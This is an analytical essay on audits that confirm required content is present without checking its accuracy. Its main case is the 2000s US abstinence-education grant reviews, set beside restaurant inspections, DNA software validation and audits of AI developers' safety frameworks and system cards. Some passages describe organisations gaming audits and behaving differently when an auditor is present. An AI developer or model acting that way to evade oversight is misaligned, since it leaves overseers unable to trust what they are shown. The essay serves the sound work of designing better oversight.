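# Audits that check required standards but not accuracy: the US abstinence education grants and AI safety

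## What an audit can check: presence, conduct, accuracy and results

In an audit, a qualified person examines an organisation, gathers evidence and reports a conclusion to people who cannot examine it themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, describes the purpose of an audit as assurance that "stated information is accurate and/or that applicable standards are being met". These are different tasks, because an auditor can confirm that an organisation meets a standard without finding out whether anything the organisation states is true.

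In the 2000s, US officials checked that the sexual-abstinence curricula they funded covered a list of required points, but did not check the facts in them. AI developers now publish safety policies and test results, and outsiders have begun to audit some of them. The question is whether those audits have the same weakness and, if so, what the people who carry out, commission or judge them can do about it.

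### The parties to an audit

ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, names three parties to this kind of work. The "responsible party", or audited party, runs the operation or supplies the information under examination. The "practitioner", or auditor, examines it. The "users", or relying party, depend on the auditor's report.

Legislators, regulators or the audited party itself may set the standard for an audit. Under ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the criteria can include policies that an organisation has specified for itself. According to ICAEW, either the audited party or the users of the audit may engage the auditor. A company can therefore write the standard, undergo the audit and hire the auditor, and the people who rely on the result may have no say.

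Problems arise when people who rely on an audit expect more than the auditor set out to provide. In July 2011 a private auditor gave Jensen Farms, a cantaloupe grower in Colorado, a "superior" rating of 96 out of 100. A listeria outbreak that began at the farm late that summer infected 146 people, 30 of whom died, according to Meat+Poultry. CIDRAP News's *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak* (2012) reports that congressional investigators found the auditor had graded the farm only against basic industry standards, not the federal guidance on produce safety. Retailers often use such audits to make sure the food they buy is safe. Yet Salon's *Food Facility Audits Largely Ignore FDA Guidance* (2012) reports that a representative of an auditing company that had graded the farm told the investigators that audits are not intended to help clients improve food safety.

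### Four kinds of check

A restaurant kitchen makes a simple example of what an auditor can and cannot learn.

A presence check establishes whether a required item is there, such as a topic, a policy, a document or a signature. In a restaurant, for example, the inspector asks to see the hygiene file. A conduct check establishes whether someone carried out a declared procedure, so the inspector reads the cleaning log or, better, watches the staff clean. An accuracy check establishes whether what the organisation states or delivers is true, using evidence that the organisation does not control. If the owner says the worktop is clean, the inspector swabs it and sends the swab to a laboratory. An outcome evaluation measures whether the programme produced its intended result, compared with what would have happened otherwise. The evaluator counts the customers who fall ill and estimates how many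 would have fallen ill without the programme.

A kitchen can follow its cleaning procedures and still have surfaces that fail cleanliness tests. Osimani, Garofalo and colleagues (2014), in *Bioluminescence ATP Monitoring for the Routine Assessment of Food Contact Surface Cleanliness*, studied an Italian university canteen that serves up to 1,200 meals a day. The canteen had adopted a written food-safety plan in 1997 and revised it twice. Staff attended two training sessions a year and cleaned according to the manual. On 40 visits over eight months, the researchers sampled ten surfaces after cleaning. They tested each surface for live bacteria and, separately, for ATP, a molecule in living cells and food residue that serves as a quick sign of dirt. The chopping board for raw meat failed the ATP limit in 77.5% of samples and the general bacterial limit in 47.5%.

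Those rates depend on the limits chosen. The researchers set the ATP limits themselves and call them arbitrary, and they took the bacterial limits from European hygiene rules for meat plants. They found no *E. coli*. The knives for customers exceeded the ATP limit in 47.5% of samples but never exceeded a bacterial limit. An accuracy check therefore needs a defensible threshold as well as independent evidence.

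Osimani and colleagues explain that chopping bones had cut grooves in the nylon board that cleaning could not easily reach, so staff could follow the procedure faithfully and still leave the board dirty. Stainless steel is easy to clean, and the researchers suspected that the high readings there came from isolated cases of hasty work. An auditor with only swab results could not tell a bad procedure from a skipped one, so the conduct check is still needed, even though it proves little by itself.

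Direct inspection is not always enough either. The review *The role of ATP bioluminescence in monitoring surface hygiene in hospital settings* includes a study by Chen and colleagues of more than 500 surfaces in Taiwanese hospitals. Over 30% of the surfaces that looked clean to an inspector exceeded the ATP limit.

Osimani and colleagues did not measure illness, so other evidence is needed on whether clean surfaces keep customers healthy. In *Restaurant Inspection Scores and Foodborne Disease*, Jones, Pavlin and colleagues (2004) analyzed 167,574 routine inspections in Tennessee. Inspectors had scored each restaurant out of 100 on 44 items, including 13 classed as critical because they were most closely related to illness. The mean score was 82.2. The 49 restaurants where outbreaks later began had a mean score of 81.2 at their last routine inspection beforehand, and the difference was not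 statistically significant.

Part of the reason is that the total score counted non-critical violations as well as critical ones. The most common violations involved floors, walls and equipment surfaces that don't touch food, and 44% of inspections with scores above 80 still found at least one critical violation. In another 1,698 inspections, restaurants scored only 60 to 80 without a single critical violation. Scores also varied by inspector, with individual inspectors' averages ranging from 69 to 92.

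Forty-nine restaurants is a small sample, and other studies suggest the opposite. *Restaurant inspection data could help prevent foodborne illness and outbreaks* (McDill, 2026) describes a University of Minnesota review in which restaurants with outbreaks more often had histories of violations in hygiene, handwashing and cross-contamination. Both findings could be right, because a total score can be nearly useless as a predictor even when particular items in it are informative. Jones and colleagues did find the two most common critical violations more often before outbreaks.

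Outcomes are also hard to evaluate. Kim, Edmundson and Hedberg (2024), in *Foodborne Illness Complaint Systems Detect, and Restaurant Inspection Programs Prevent...*, compared 70 local agencies in the US. Those with a central database of complaints reported about twice as many outbreaks as those without one, presumably because they found outbreaks that the others missed. A low count may therefore mean safe restaurants or poor surveillance. Evaluators also lack a large uninspected group for comparison because, as Jones and colleagues point out, US health departments inspect restaurants everywhere.

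### What an AI developer delivers

An AI developer's safety programme consists of documents, test results and controls inside the company. Two of the documents need a definition.

A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it will identify, test for and limit severe risks from its models. Companies began publishing these in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of them. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would need stronger protection. One of OpenAI's thresholds, for instance, is the ability to give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The developer commits to testing for such abilities, protecting the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft, and restricting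 misuse after release. Most of the twelve also include conditions under which the developer would halt release or development.

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing the safety tests it ran and what it concluded. The framework sets out what the company will do in general, and the card is its account of what it did for that model.

An auditor could examine these and four other things, and being inaccurate means something different for each.

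| What the developer delivers | What being inaccurate would mean |
|---|---|
| Safety framework | The company works by other rules in practice, or its thresholds lie above the point where the danger begins. |
| Capability tests | The results understate what the model can do for a capable and persistent user. |
| Safeguards, such as refusals and filters | People can get round them more easily than the developer states. |
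| Security measures | An intruder of the kind the developer expects to keep out could steal the weights. |
| System card | The developer misdescribes its tests, leaves out bad results or draws a conclusion that the results do not support. |
| Incident reports | Incidents are missing, or the developer gets their cause or severity wrong. |

All four kinds of check apply to AI companies' safety frameworks. METR's comparison of twelve frameworks includes a presence check, a count of which elements appear in each. Nine contain capability thresholds, seven contain an intention to draw out a model's full abilities in testing, and all twelve contain something on accountability. METR defines accountability as "intentions to implement" oversight, so a company can be counted without having any working oversight. METR says in its index of published company policies that it does not endorse their substance.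 The count is also partly out of date, since it covers version 2.2 of the policy from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and the index lists version 3.1.

A conduct check would also confirm that the developer ran its tests before release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives the example of a biological weapons test built on questions about pathogens, which might measure general knowledge of microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon. As with the nylon chopping board, a developer could run that test exactly as promised, report the score honestly and still be wrong about the danger. The Forum is an industry body whose members include AI developers, so this concern is not limited to the industry's critics.

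Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 published test results on 5,816 AI models. They score how completely people have documented each test, and they describe the score's limitation as "adequacy not rigor", since someone can fill in every field and still have run a poor test. Checking the results themselves takes a second measurement, and for 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a result. Among 181 measurements that several organisations had reported, 94 (51.9%) differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold.

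Different settings or chance can produce a gap of this size, so it is not evidence that anybody reported falsely. Most of the collection also concerns general ability, and independent reporting is more common for safety tests. Still, a reader who relies on a single published score is using a number that another competent tester might well not reproduce.

### Hollow audits and gamed audits

An audit is hollow when a good programme and a bad one would both pass, so the result gives no information about the programme's substance. The audited party games an audit when it knowingly exploits this weakness. Hollow audits make gaming easy, but an honest organisation can also pass one and then believe that its programme is sound.

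Forensic science has a well-documented case of hollowness in which nobody has shown gaming. US crime laboratories use software to estimate how strongly a DNA sample from a crime scene points to a particular person, and each laboratory must validate the software before using it in casework. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) compared five published validation reports, which they treat as audits, with ASB 018, the standard for such work. They concluded that all five could be read as compliant. But the standard's developers had wanted laboratories to find out where the software fails and restrict its use accordingly, and none of the five reports set such limits. The reports also left out details that an outsider would need to verify their claims.

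Jin and colleagues attribute the gaps to the wording of the standard, which leaves concepts undefined and asks laboratories to "address" or "consider" various matters. A laboratory can do that with little or no testing. The sample is only five reports, and the researchers themselves judged that the reports comply. But in *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court counted compliance in favour of admitting the software's output as evidence. Jin and colleagues use the term "audit washing" for audits that lend credibility to an inadequate system in this way, whether or not anyone intends it.

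People can build audits like this without meaning to. The accounting scholar Michael Power, quoted in *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), described auditing as "an active process of making things auditable". Organisations that expect an audit produce things an auditor can inspect, and a file is much easier to produce and inspect than a clean worktop.

The distinction between a hollow audit and gaming matters mainly because they require different evidence. To show that an audit is hollow, one can check the standard and some passing reports to see whether a poor programme would also have passed, or compare those who pass with those who fail on some independent measure, much as Jones and colleagues did with outbreaks. Neither method requires evidence of anyone's motives. An accusation of gaming needs evidence of purpose, such as internal messages, or a pattern that is hard to explain innocently,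 such as behaviour that changes whenever the auditor is present. A better-written standard may fix a hollow audit, but it helps less against a company that will look for gaps in the new standard.

Much of the evidence of gaming would be inside the company, where an auditor sees only what the company agrees to show. Brundage and colleagues therefore treat ruling out deception as harder than ruling out error. They reserve it for the most demanding of the audits they propose, which they consider not yet feasible for AI developers.

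## How the US reviewed abstinence curricula without checking the facts in them

From the late 1990s the US government paid states and local organisations to teach teenagers to abstain from sex until marriage. For the two largest sets of grants, officials checked whether the programmes covered the required points, but not whether they were accurate.

The fullest account of this review is *Abstinence Education* (2006), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO staff read grant documents from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which paid for the teaching, and interviewed the officials in charge. They also interviewed officials in the ten states that received the most money from the state grants.

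### The grants and the eight required points

HHS ran three main abstinence programmes. Starting in fiscal year 1998, the State Program gave money to states, and each state decided how to spend it. The Community-Based Program started in fiscal year 2001 and gave grants directly to organisations, including school districts and faith groups. By 2006 the Administration for Children and Families (ACF) had taken over both from another part of HHS. The Office of Population Affairs (OPA) ran the third programme, Adolescent Family Life, which was older and smaller.

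HHS's funding for the three programmes rose from about $73 million in fiscal year 2001 to about $158 million in 2005. Nearly all of the increase went to the Community-Based Program, which grew from $20 million to $104 million. The State Program stayed a little above $40 million. OPA's programme received $13 million in 2005, so ACF's two programmes received more than nine-tenths of that year's money.

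All three had to follow the same definition of abstinence education, which Congress wrote for the State Program in 1996. The definition has eight points, lettered A to H, and officials called it the A–H definition. For the Community-Based Program, ACF later divided six of the eight points into 13 themes.

| Point | What a funded programme had to do | ACF's themes from fiscal year 2006 |
|---|---|---|
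| A | Have as its only purpose teaching the benefits of abstaining from sex | None of its own |
| B | Teach abstinence outside marriage as the standard for school-age children | Abstinence as the standard; returning to abstinence |
| C | Teach that only abstinence is certain to prevent pregnancy outside marriage and sexually transmitted disease | Pregnancy; disease |
| D | Teach that faithful marriage is the standard for sexual activity | Sex within marriage; the emotional side of sex |
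| E | Teach that sex outside marriage is likely to do psychological and physical harm | Psychological harm; other harms, such as leaving school early |
| F | Teach that having children outside marriage is likely to harm the child, the parents and society | Harm to the child; effects on adults and society |
| G | Teach how to refuse sexual advances, and how alcohol and drugs make people more vulnerable to them | Goals and character; refusal skills; alcohol and drugs |
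| H | Teach the importance of becoming self-sufficient before having sex | None of its own |

Points B and D of the definition set standards of behaviour, while points C, E and F are factual claims about what happens to people, which can be tested against evidence. By including these claims, Congress had in effect decided what funded programmes would teach on some factual questions. An official could confirm that a curriculum agreed with point E without learning whether the evidence supported point E or whether the curriculum described that evidence correctly.

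### What officials did with an application

Until fiscal year 2006, applicants to ACF's two programmes did not have to submit the materials they planned to teach from. In its 2005 funding announcement, *Community-Based Abstinence Education* (Federal Register), ACF instead required Community-Based applicants to summarise each curriculum and show in the summary that it was consistent with all eight points. Anyone judging compliance that year relied on the applicant's own description.

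For fiscal year 2006, the Administration for Children and Families (ACF) began requiring Community-Based applicants to submit the curricula themselves. Its *Guidance Regarding Curriculum Content* required staff to do a content analysis to determine whether at least 70% of the material related directly to the 13 themes and whether the curriculum "adequately addressed" each one. No theme could take up too much or too little of the curriculum. ACF also barred material that promoted contraception or was inconsistent with the eight points.

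This presence check took much more work than confirming that a file exists, because a reader had to go through a whole curriculum, sort its contents by theme and estimate the proportions. But ACF officials told GAO that they reviewed the materials only to check that these covered everything in the programme's scope, such as the A–H definition. ACF did not review materials for scientific accuracy when it assessed applications or as a routine part of later oversight, and it did not require grantees to do so. The agency that previously ran the two programmes had not reviewed materials for accuracy either.

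People from outside the government also assessed the applications. Waxman (2006), the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Government Reform, wrote to the head of HHS that ACF had announced a panel of experts in abstinence education, youth development and social services, but had not mentioned any review for scientific or medical accuracy. A specialist in youth development may be better at judging whether a course suits 13-year-olds than at noticing an outdated infection rate.

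The State Program was checked even less. In 2006, states still did not have to submit curricula. ACF reviewed a state's goals, need for the money, approach, budget and compliance with the A–H definition without seeing the teaching materials. Many states passed the money on to local organisations, so the federal official who approved the grant could be two steps removed from the materials a teacher handed out.

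### How a false failure rate would pass

Contraceptive failure rates are an example of what the 2006 review could and could not catch. Theme C1, one of 13, was that abstinence is the only certain way to avoid pregnancy outside marriage. ACF listed "the published failure rates associated with contraceptives" among its examples of how to teach this, and asked for references. HHS later described this item to GAO as a requirement, but the guidance is less clear, because elsewhere in it ACF wrote of information on contraceptives "if included".

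Suppose the published failure rate for a contraceptive is 15% a year, and a curriculum gives it as 50%. A reviewer who follows the guidance would still pass the curriculum on theme C1, because it includes material on that theme and gives a reference, as ACF asked. The page with the false figure would count towards the 70% of the curriculum that must relate to the themes. The page also doesn't promote contraception, and it supports the message that only abstinence is certain.

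If the same page gave the correct figure, the curriculum would still pass, for the same reasons. The check is hollow because the reviewer's approval gives no information about whether the figure is right. An accurate page on an unrelated subject, such as nutrition, would hurt the application more than the false figure does, because it would lower the share of material related to the themes.

ACF's written standard was better than its review. It required accuracy by asking for *published* rates, and 50% is not the published rate, so a strict reviewer could have rejected the page. But ACF's officials told GAO that they read for coverage. To enforce the word "published", someone would have had to look up the reference and compare the numbers.

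The review may also have been more likely to catch errors that favoured contraception than errors that counted against it. A curriculum that gave a contraceptive failure rate of 2% instead of 15% might have attracted attention because a reader could take the low figure as promoting contraception. An exaggerated rate could not be read that way. This is an inference from the rules, since GAO reported no case of either kind. The rules on references had a similar slant. The Guttmacher Institute, a research and advocacy organisation that supports reproductive rights, pointed out that ACF asked for references on contraceptive failure and the harms of sexually transmitted disease, but not on the benefits of abstinence.

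### The reviewers who did check facts

OPA, in the same department, checked the facts in the materials its grantees used. Applicants sent summaries, and OPA chose whom to fund without reviewing accuracy. After the award, a medical education specialist read the printed materials and watched the videos, consulting several part-time medical experts. Grantees could not use any material until the specialist approved it.

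This arrangement came out of a lawsuit, a history that ACF's programmes did not share. OPA officials told GAO that they began reviewing materials while the programme was in litigation, and in 1993 OPA agreed to continue as part of a settlement. The settlement expired in 1998, but OPA kept the review as policy.

The specialist did find errors. In fiscal year 2005, OPA refused to let a grantee use a pamphlet on sexually transmitted diseases because it considered some statements incomplete or inaccurate. One statement, that hepatitis B has no cure, was incomplete in OPA's view because it didn't mention that a vaccine prevents the disease. OPA officials told GAO that errors often came from outdated information.

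Another correction introduced wording that students could easily misread. A grantee had told students in a true/false quiz that the only completely effective way to avoid disease or unwanted pregnancy was not to have sexual intercourse. Other sexual contact can also transmit disease, so the statement was too narrow. The specialist changed the ending and approved the wording "to not have sexual intercourse and engage in other risky behaviors". Presumably the specialist meant that students should avoid both. Read literally, the new wording could mean that students should engage in the other risky behaviours, or only that they should not combine them with intercourse.

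One clumsy sentence shows that an accuracy check can introduce its own mistakes, but it is too little to conclude that OPA's reviews were poor in general. GAO did not assess the quality of the reviews.

Five of the ten states that GAO contacted had also chosen to check accuracy. Some did so because of state law or earlier lawsuits. Michigan's school code, for instance, says sex education materials must not be "medically inaccurate". All five states used medical professionals, who in some states included nurses, gynaecologists and paediatricians. Some states gave their staff worksheets for recording each error or confirming each statement.

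One state had a particularly clear rule that every statistic or scientific statement needed a source from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, or from a peer-reviewed medical journal. Grantees had to remove any statement without such a source until they could supply one. State officials also sat in on classes to hear what teachers told students, which they could not learn from the printed curriculum.

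Officials from two of the five states told GAO that they had found errors. In one state, the materials suggested that HIV can pass through condoms because latex is porous. The same state corrected a statement that the human papillomavirus is "present for life" in anyone who catches it, which is wrong in almost all cases. The other three states may have had accurate materials or less careful reviewers, and GAO's interviews do not show which.

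GAO reported only that the other five states had not chosen to run such reviews. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU 2017) found that New York, one of GAO's ten states, did not monitor its grantees' materials for accuracy. The ten states were the largest recipients rather than a random sample, so the share of states running such reviews may not be half nationwide.

ACF could have covered a large part of its programme by asking for the results of accuracy reviews that OPA and some states had done. Community-Based grantees used 58 different curricula in fiscal year 2005, but more than half of the grantees used at least one of the same five. OPA had already reviewed three of those five for its own grantees and was working on a fourth. Four of the five states with accuracy reviews had also each examined at least one of these curricula. GAO gave no figures for the cost of OPA's reviews,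 but one specialist with part-time help was handling the materials of a programme that funded 58 projects in 2006.

### The 2004 congressional review and its critics

Before GAO began its work, the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Government Reform had checked for scientific errors in the 13 curricula that Community-Based grantees used most. In December 2004 they reported that 11 of the 13 contained errors or distortions. According to Waxman, for whom the staff prepared the report, more than two-thirds of the programmes in 2003 used at least one of the 11.

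Some of the errors were simple. *Abstinence-Only Curricula Misleading, Report Says* (Honawar, 2004) reports that students were being taught that touching another person's genitals can cause pregnancy. *The Faulty Science of Abstinence-Only Education* (Center for Effective Government) describes a curriculum that said the data did not support the "popular claim" that condoms help prevent the spread of sexually transmitted diseases. Another curriculum put the failure rate of condoms against HIV at 31% (The Advocate, 2004). Under ACF's later guidance, that figure would have helped to cover theme C2, on sexually transmitted disease, because ACF's examples for the theme included teaching the limits of contraception against disease, and ACF did not ask for a reference on that item.

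The House staff also found the claim that HIV can pass through condoms. A state official described the same error to GAO, so the finding has a source besides the partisan committee staff.

The figure of 11 out of 13 is the number of curricula with at least one problem, not the share of statements that were false. A long curriculum with two bad sentences counts the same as one with errors throughout. The staff chose the curricula by popularity, which is sensible for learning what most students were hearing, but the result does not describe the less common ones. Some of the problems were also not errors of fact in the ordinary sense. The House Oversight Committee's *Abstinence-Only Education* summarises the charges as including the blurring of religion and science and the treatment of stereotypes about girls and boys as scientific fact. Reviewers are more likely to disagree about those charges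 than about whether latex is porous.

HHS rejected the report. Alma Golden, its deputy assistant secretary for population affairs, said the issues "have been raised before and discredited" and accused the critics of taking information out of context for political reasons, Baptist Press reports. Picking sentences from a long curriculum does risk taking them out of context, and reading the page around each one would test the charge. One publisher told The Washington Times (2004) that its materials were accurate and had been reviewed by physicians. If so, that publisher had at least tried to check accuracy, though with reviewers it chose itself.

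The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organisation, published a longer reply the day after the report came out. *Waxman Report Is Riddled with Errors and Inaccuracies* (Pardue, 2004) argued that ten evaluations had found abstinence education effective, that teenagers who pledged to remain virgins had better outcomes, and that parents wanted schools to teach abstinence. These claims concern results and values, so a curriculum could still be wrong about condoms even if all of them were correct. Pardue did not defend the curricula's statements about condoms or about how pregnancy occurs.

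The reply did address the content of the curricula on one point. The House staff had objected to teaching that sexual activity can lead to mental-health problems. Pardue cited a national survey in which sexually active girls were more than three times as likely to be depressed as girls who were not sexually active, and sexually active boys more than twice as likely as other boys. These figures are evidence of a correlation, but they do not establish which came first or whether something else, such as trouble at home, caused both. A curriculum could accurately report the correlation, but the figures do not support telling students that sex causes depression.

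This is a harder case than the claim about porous latex, partly because Congress required grantees, under Point E, to teach that sex outside marriage is *likely* to have harmful psychological effects. A conscientious accuracy reviewer could therefore have wanted to soften a statement that the law required.

### HHS's defence and GAO's replies

In January 2005, Waxman and other members of Congress asked GAO to examine how HHS determined whether abstinence education materials were accurate. GAO sent HHS a draft of its findings in 2006. HHS disagreed with the central finding, which was that ACF did not review materials for scientific accuracy or require grantees to do so.

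Everyone who applies for federal assistance signs an attestation on Standard Form 424 that all data in the application are "true and correct", and HHS argued that this covered the data in a curriculum. GAO replied that State Program applicants did not submit curricula, so their attestations could not cover any. Community-Based applicants did submit curricula in 2006, but nothing they signed specifically required them to assure scientific accuracy. GAO added that OPA and the states had still found errors in abstinence materials.

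The attestation has another weakness that GAO did not mention. The director of a youth charity may believe that HIV passes through latex because they read it in a professionally printed textbook, and so sign the form honestly even though the textbook is wrong.

HHS also defended the content of ACF's standards, writing that each had "robust backing in scientific literature" and that two dealt specifically with contraceptive failure and sexually transmitted disease. GAO answered that requiring a type of information does not ensure its accuracy, since a failure rate in a curriculum may be outdated, incomplete or wrong. HHS was defending the list of topics, and every topic on it could have been scientifically sound even if a curriculum's statements about it were false.

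HHS had a better argument in its requirement for references, which make accuracy much easier to check. The state that insisted on CDC or journal sources had based its whole review on them. GAO replied, as before, that including information does not make it accurate. That slightly understates the point, because references help only if someone reads them. HHS said its staff checked curricula for compliance with the standards, but did not describe them comparing figures in a curriculum with those in its sources.

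HHS then said that if ACF found an inaccuracy, or someone reported one, ACF worked with the grantee to correct it. HHS added that two errors described in GAO's draft "were corrected before GAO even began working on the report". GAO included the correction policy in its final report. It believed that OPA had found the two errors through its accuracy reviews, and saw this as a reason for ACF to run such reviews too.

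GAO's argument was stronger than HHS's. HHS wrote that ACF knew of only a "few cases" of inaccuracy, but an office that does not look for errors will know of few, however many there are. By writing about corrections, HHS also accepted that some abstinence materials had contained errors, which is hard to reconcile with its statement two years earlier that the issues had been "discredited".

HHS's remaining objection was that GAO had never defined "scientific accuracy", so nobody could tell what criteria were behind its recommendation. GAO conceded that it had not defined the term, but replied that its task was to describe the efforts of HHS and the states to review accuracy, not to judge their criteria or the quality of their reviews.

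That reply is enough to defend GAO's finding, because GAO did not need to define accuracy to establish that an office never checked for it. It is a weaker defence of the recommendation that HHS develop procedures to help assure accuracy. To follow that recommendation, officials would have to decide which sources count, how old a statistic can be, whether a true but incomplete statement (like the one about hepatitis B) is an error, and how to handle claims on which the evidence is mixed. The five states had worked out their own answers. The rule about CDC and journal sources is usable, although journals disagree with each other and a genuine source may not support the sentence that cites it.

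To carry out its recommendation, GAO suggested that HHS could either extend OPA's kind of review to the Community-Based Program and require states to run their own reviews, or have grantees in both programmes sign a written assurance that their materials were accurate. HHS agreed to consider requiring the assurance.

A specific assurance would have improved on Standard Form 424 by telling grantees that they were answerable for the facts in their curricula, and some might have gone back to check. On its own, however, it would still have left ACF relying on the grantee's word. One of the five states used an assurance more sensibly, requiring a signed one in addition to reviewing the materials itself. ACF did eventually get outside help with checking facts. GAO reported in 2026 that ACF's contractors identify medical accuracy issues in the curricula of a successor programme.

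### Whether anyone gamed the review

There is strong evidence, most of it from ACF itself, that ACF's review did not test whether curricula were accurate. Its officials said they checked whether curricula covered the required topics, which cannot distinguish a curriculum with true facts from one with false facts on the same topics. This conclusion does not depend on the House staff's count or on anyone's view of abstinence education.

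The evidence about particular curricula is less direct. The House staff examined curricula in use in 2003, before applicants had to submit them. The errors OPA found were in materials for its own programme, and those the state officials found were in materials for the State Program. None of these reviewers identified a false statement that ACF's staff had read in 2006 and let through. GAO also said that the extent of inaccuracy in federally funded materials was unknown.

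It would be gaming only if a grantee or publisher knew a statement was false and kept it because reviewers would not check. No one produced evidence of that. The reported errors do tend to favour the programme's message, since several exaggerate the failings of condoms and none exaggerates their benefits. People who wanted to frighten teenagers would tend to make such errors, but so would sincere authors who did not look hard at figures that supported their views. The pattern may also reflect which errors were reported, since critics of abstinence education were looking for errors of this kind and might not have reported a curriculum that overstated the benefits of condoms.

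Publishers' responses to corrections are more informative, because a publisher who keeps a false statement after being corrected can no longer claim not to know about the error. GAO reported that a representative of WAIT Training, one of the five most common curricula in the Community-Based Program, said the company had revised its text partly in response to the congressional review. The company made those changes without any accuracy requirement from ACF, after outsiders had read the curriculum and published what they found.

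## What happened when accuracy checks were added to the grants

In October 2006, two weeks after reporting that ACF did not check abstinence curricula for accuracy, GAO wrote to HHS about a law that already required some of them to be accurate. ACF then asked grantees to vouch for their materials' accuracy and planned to compare curricula with their sources. In 2010 Congress defined accuracy in the law for a new set of grants. In 2025, with that definition in force, ACF requested California's curricula for an accuracy review but ended the state's grant without doing the review.

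### A law that HHS said did not apply

Section 317P of the Public Health Service Act, which Congress passed in 2000, covers mass-produced educational materials "specifically designed to address" sexually transmitted diseases. When HHS or its grantees prepare such materials, they must include information on how well condoms prevent the disease in question, and that information must be medically accurate.

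GAO noted in its letter that the law's sponsor, Representative Tom Coburn, was worried that women wrongly believed condoms prevented human papillomavirus. He wanted to stop people from overstating what condoms could do, but the same requirement would also apply to an abstinence curriculum that understated it.

HHS told GAO in July 2006 that the law did not apply to abstinence grants. It argued that the programmes' main purpose was not to address disease, that grantees discussed disease only as part of teaching abstinence, and that they wrote for particular groups of young people rather than the general public.

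GAO was not persuaded, because ACF itself told grantees to include sexually transmitted disease in their curricula, and material with another main purpose could still cover the subject in enough detail to come under the law. GAO gave the example of a student workbook, commonly used by grantees, in which one of the eight chapters described several diseases, including HIV and human papillomavirus. The chapter made general statements about condoms but did not tell students how well condoms prevent any of these diseases. GAO did not find that the workbook broke the law, because it had not assessed any materials for compliance.

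HHS then accepted the law and mentioned the requirement in its 2007 funding announcement for the Community-Based Program, but it kept much of the reasoning it had used to exclude its grantees. According to GAO's later account, the announcement applied the requirement only to materials that "as their primary purpose" are about sexually transmitted diseases, although GAO had argued that the purpose did not have to be primary. Under HHS's wording, a pamphlet on chlamydia would have to cover condoms, but the workbook's publisher could argue that the book was mainly about abstinence.

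### Signed assurances

In fiscal year 2007, ACF began requiring Community-Based grantees to sign an assurance that the materials they proposed to use were accurate. An ACF official told GAO that states would also have to sign one starting in fiscal year 2008.

The assurance increased grantees' liability, because ACF could hold them to their signatures if a figure turned out to be false. But like the general attestation on Standard Form 424, it involved no testing, and a grantee who believed a false statement could still sign honestly.

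The assurance was probably weaker for the State Program. Many states passed their grants on to local organisations, so a state official could be signing for materials that other people had chosen. ACF also planned to ask states to describe how they reviewed accuracy. But reading a description is only a presence check, because a state with a well-written plan and no reviewer could pass just as a state with a careful medical reviewer could. To tell them apart, ACF would have to ask for something that only a working review produces, such as the reviewer's list of corrections.

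### Comparing the curriculum with its sources

The ACF official also described a more demanding review for the Community-Based grantees of fiscal year 2007. First, a research analyst would check that every statement in a curriculum cited a source document. Then a health professional would compare the information in the curriculum with the source.

The analyst's step is a presence check that needs no medical training, so the health professional has more time to read sources. The table shows both steps applied to some errors, most of them similar to those reviewers had found or GAO had warned about.

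| Error in the teaching | Analyst looks for a reference | Health professional compares text and source |
|---|---|---|
| A contraceptive failure rate of 50%, citing a source that gives 15% | Passes | Caught |
| HIV passes through latex, with no reference | Caught | Not needed |
| An infection rate copied correctly from an old report | Passes | Caught only if the reviewer knows the newer figure |
| "Hepatitis B has no cure", with a good source but no mention of the vaccine | Passes | Caught only if the reviewer looks beyond the statement |
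| A chapter on disease that leaves out how well condoms work | Passes | Probably missed, because there is no statement to compare |
| A false claim that a teacher makes aloud in class | Missed | Missed |

The health professional's comparison is a limited accuracy check. It establishes that the author reported a source correctly, but the author chose the source. A curriculum could quote a discredited study word for word and pass. OPA's officials had found that errors often came from outdated information, and a curriculum that copied those errors faithfully from an old source would also pass. The state that accepted only CDC or peer-reviewed sources had partly solved the problem, although an old journal article would still have met its rule.

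The second step is also easier to drop. If ACF ran short of money and stopped paying the health professional, every statement in an approved curriculum would still have a reference, and the file would look much the same. Someone auditing such a review should therefore read a few of the cited sources. ACF was still putting the process in place in April 2008, so GAO could describe it but not report how many errors it caught.

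### The definition Congress wrote

HHS had complained in 2006 that GAO never defined "scientific accuracy". Congress supplied a definition in 2010, when it created the Personal Responsibility Education Program (PREP), which funds teaching about both abstinence and contraception. In 2018 it applied the same definition to Sexual Risk Avoidance Education, the successor to the State Program. Ann Aiken, a federal judge in Oregon, set out the definition in a ruling on both programmes, *Opinion and Order* (2025).

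Both laws require teaching to be "medically accurate and complete". The weight of research using accepted scientific methods must verify or support the information. The information must also either have appeared in peer-reviewed journals, where applicable, or be recognised as accurate, objective and complete by leading professional organisations and agencies with relevant expertise.

This standard addresses several errors that ACF's two steps could miss. An author cannot rely on one unusual study, however carefully quoted, if most of the research contradicts it. The word "complete" gives a reviewer grounds to ask for missing information about the hepatitis B vaccine or condoms. The evidence also comes from sources outside the grantee and the government.

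Someone still has to check curricula against the standard often enough to catch changes in the research. HHS told Aiken's court that it typically reviews medical accuracy every five years, though it may do so more often. On a five-year schedule, a curriculum could pass review and then contain an outdated infection rate for four years before the next check.

### California's cancelled accuracy review

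On 27 March 2025 ACF asked California for all the curricula and other materials it used under PREP, to review them for medical accuracy. In April it asked every other PREP grantee for the same. Andrew Gradison, the acting head of ACF, said in *ACF Instructs All PREP Grantees to Submit Sex-Ed Curricula for Review* (2025) that the agency had a "statutory duty" to ensure that the teaching was medically accurate and age appropriate.

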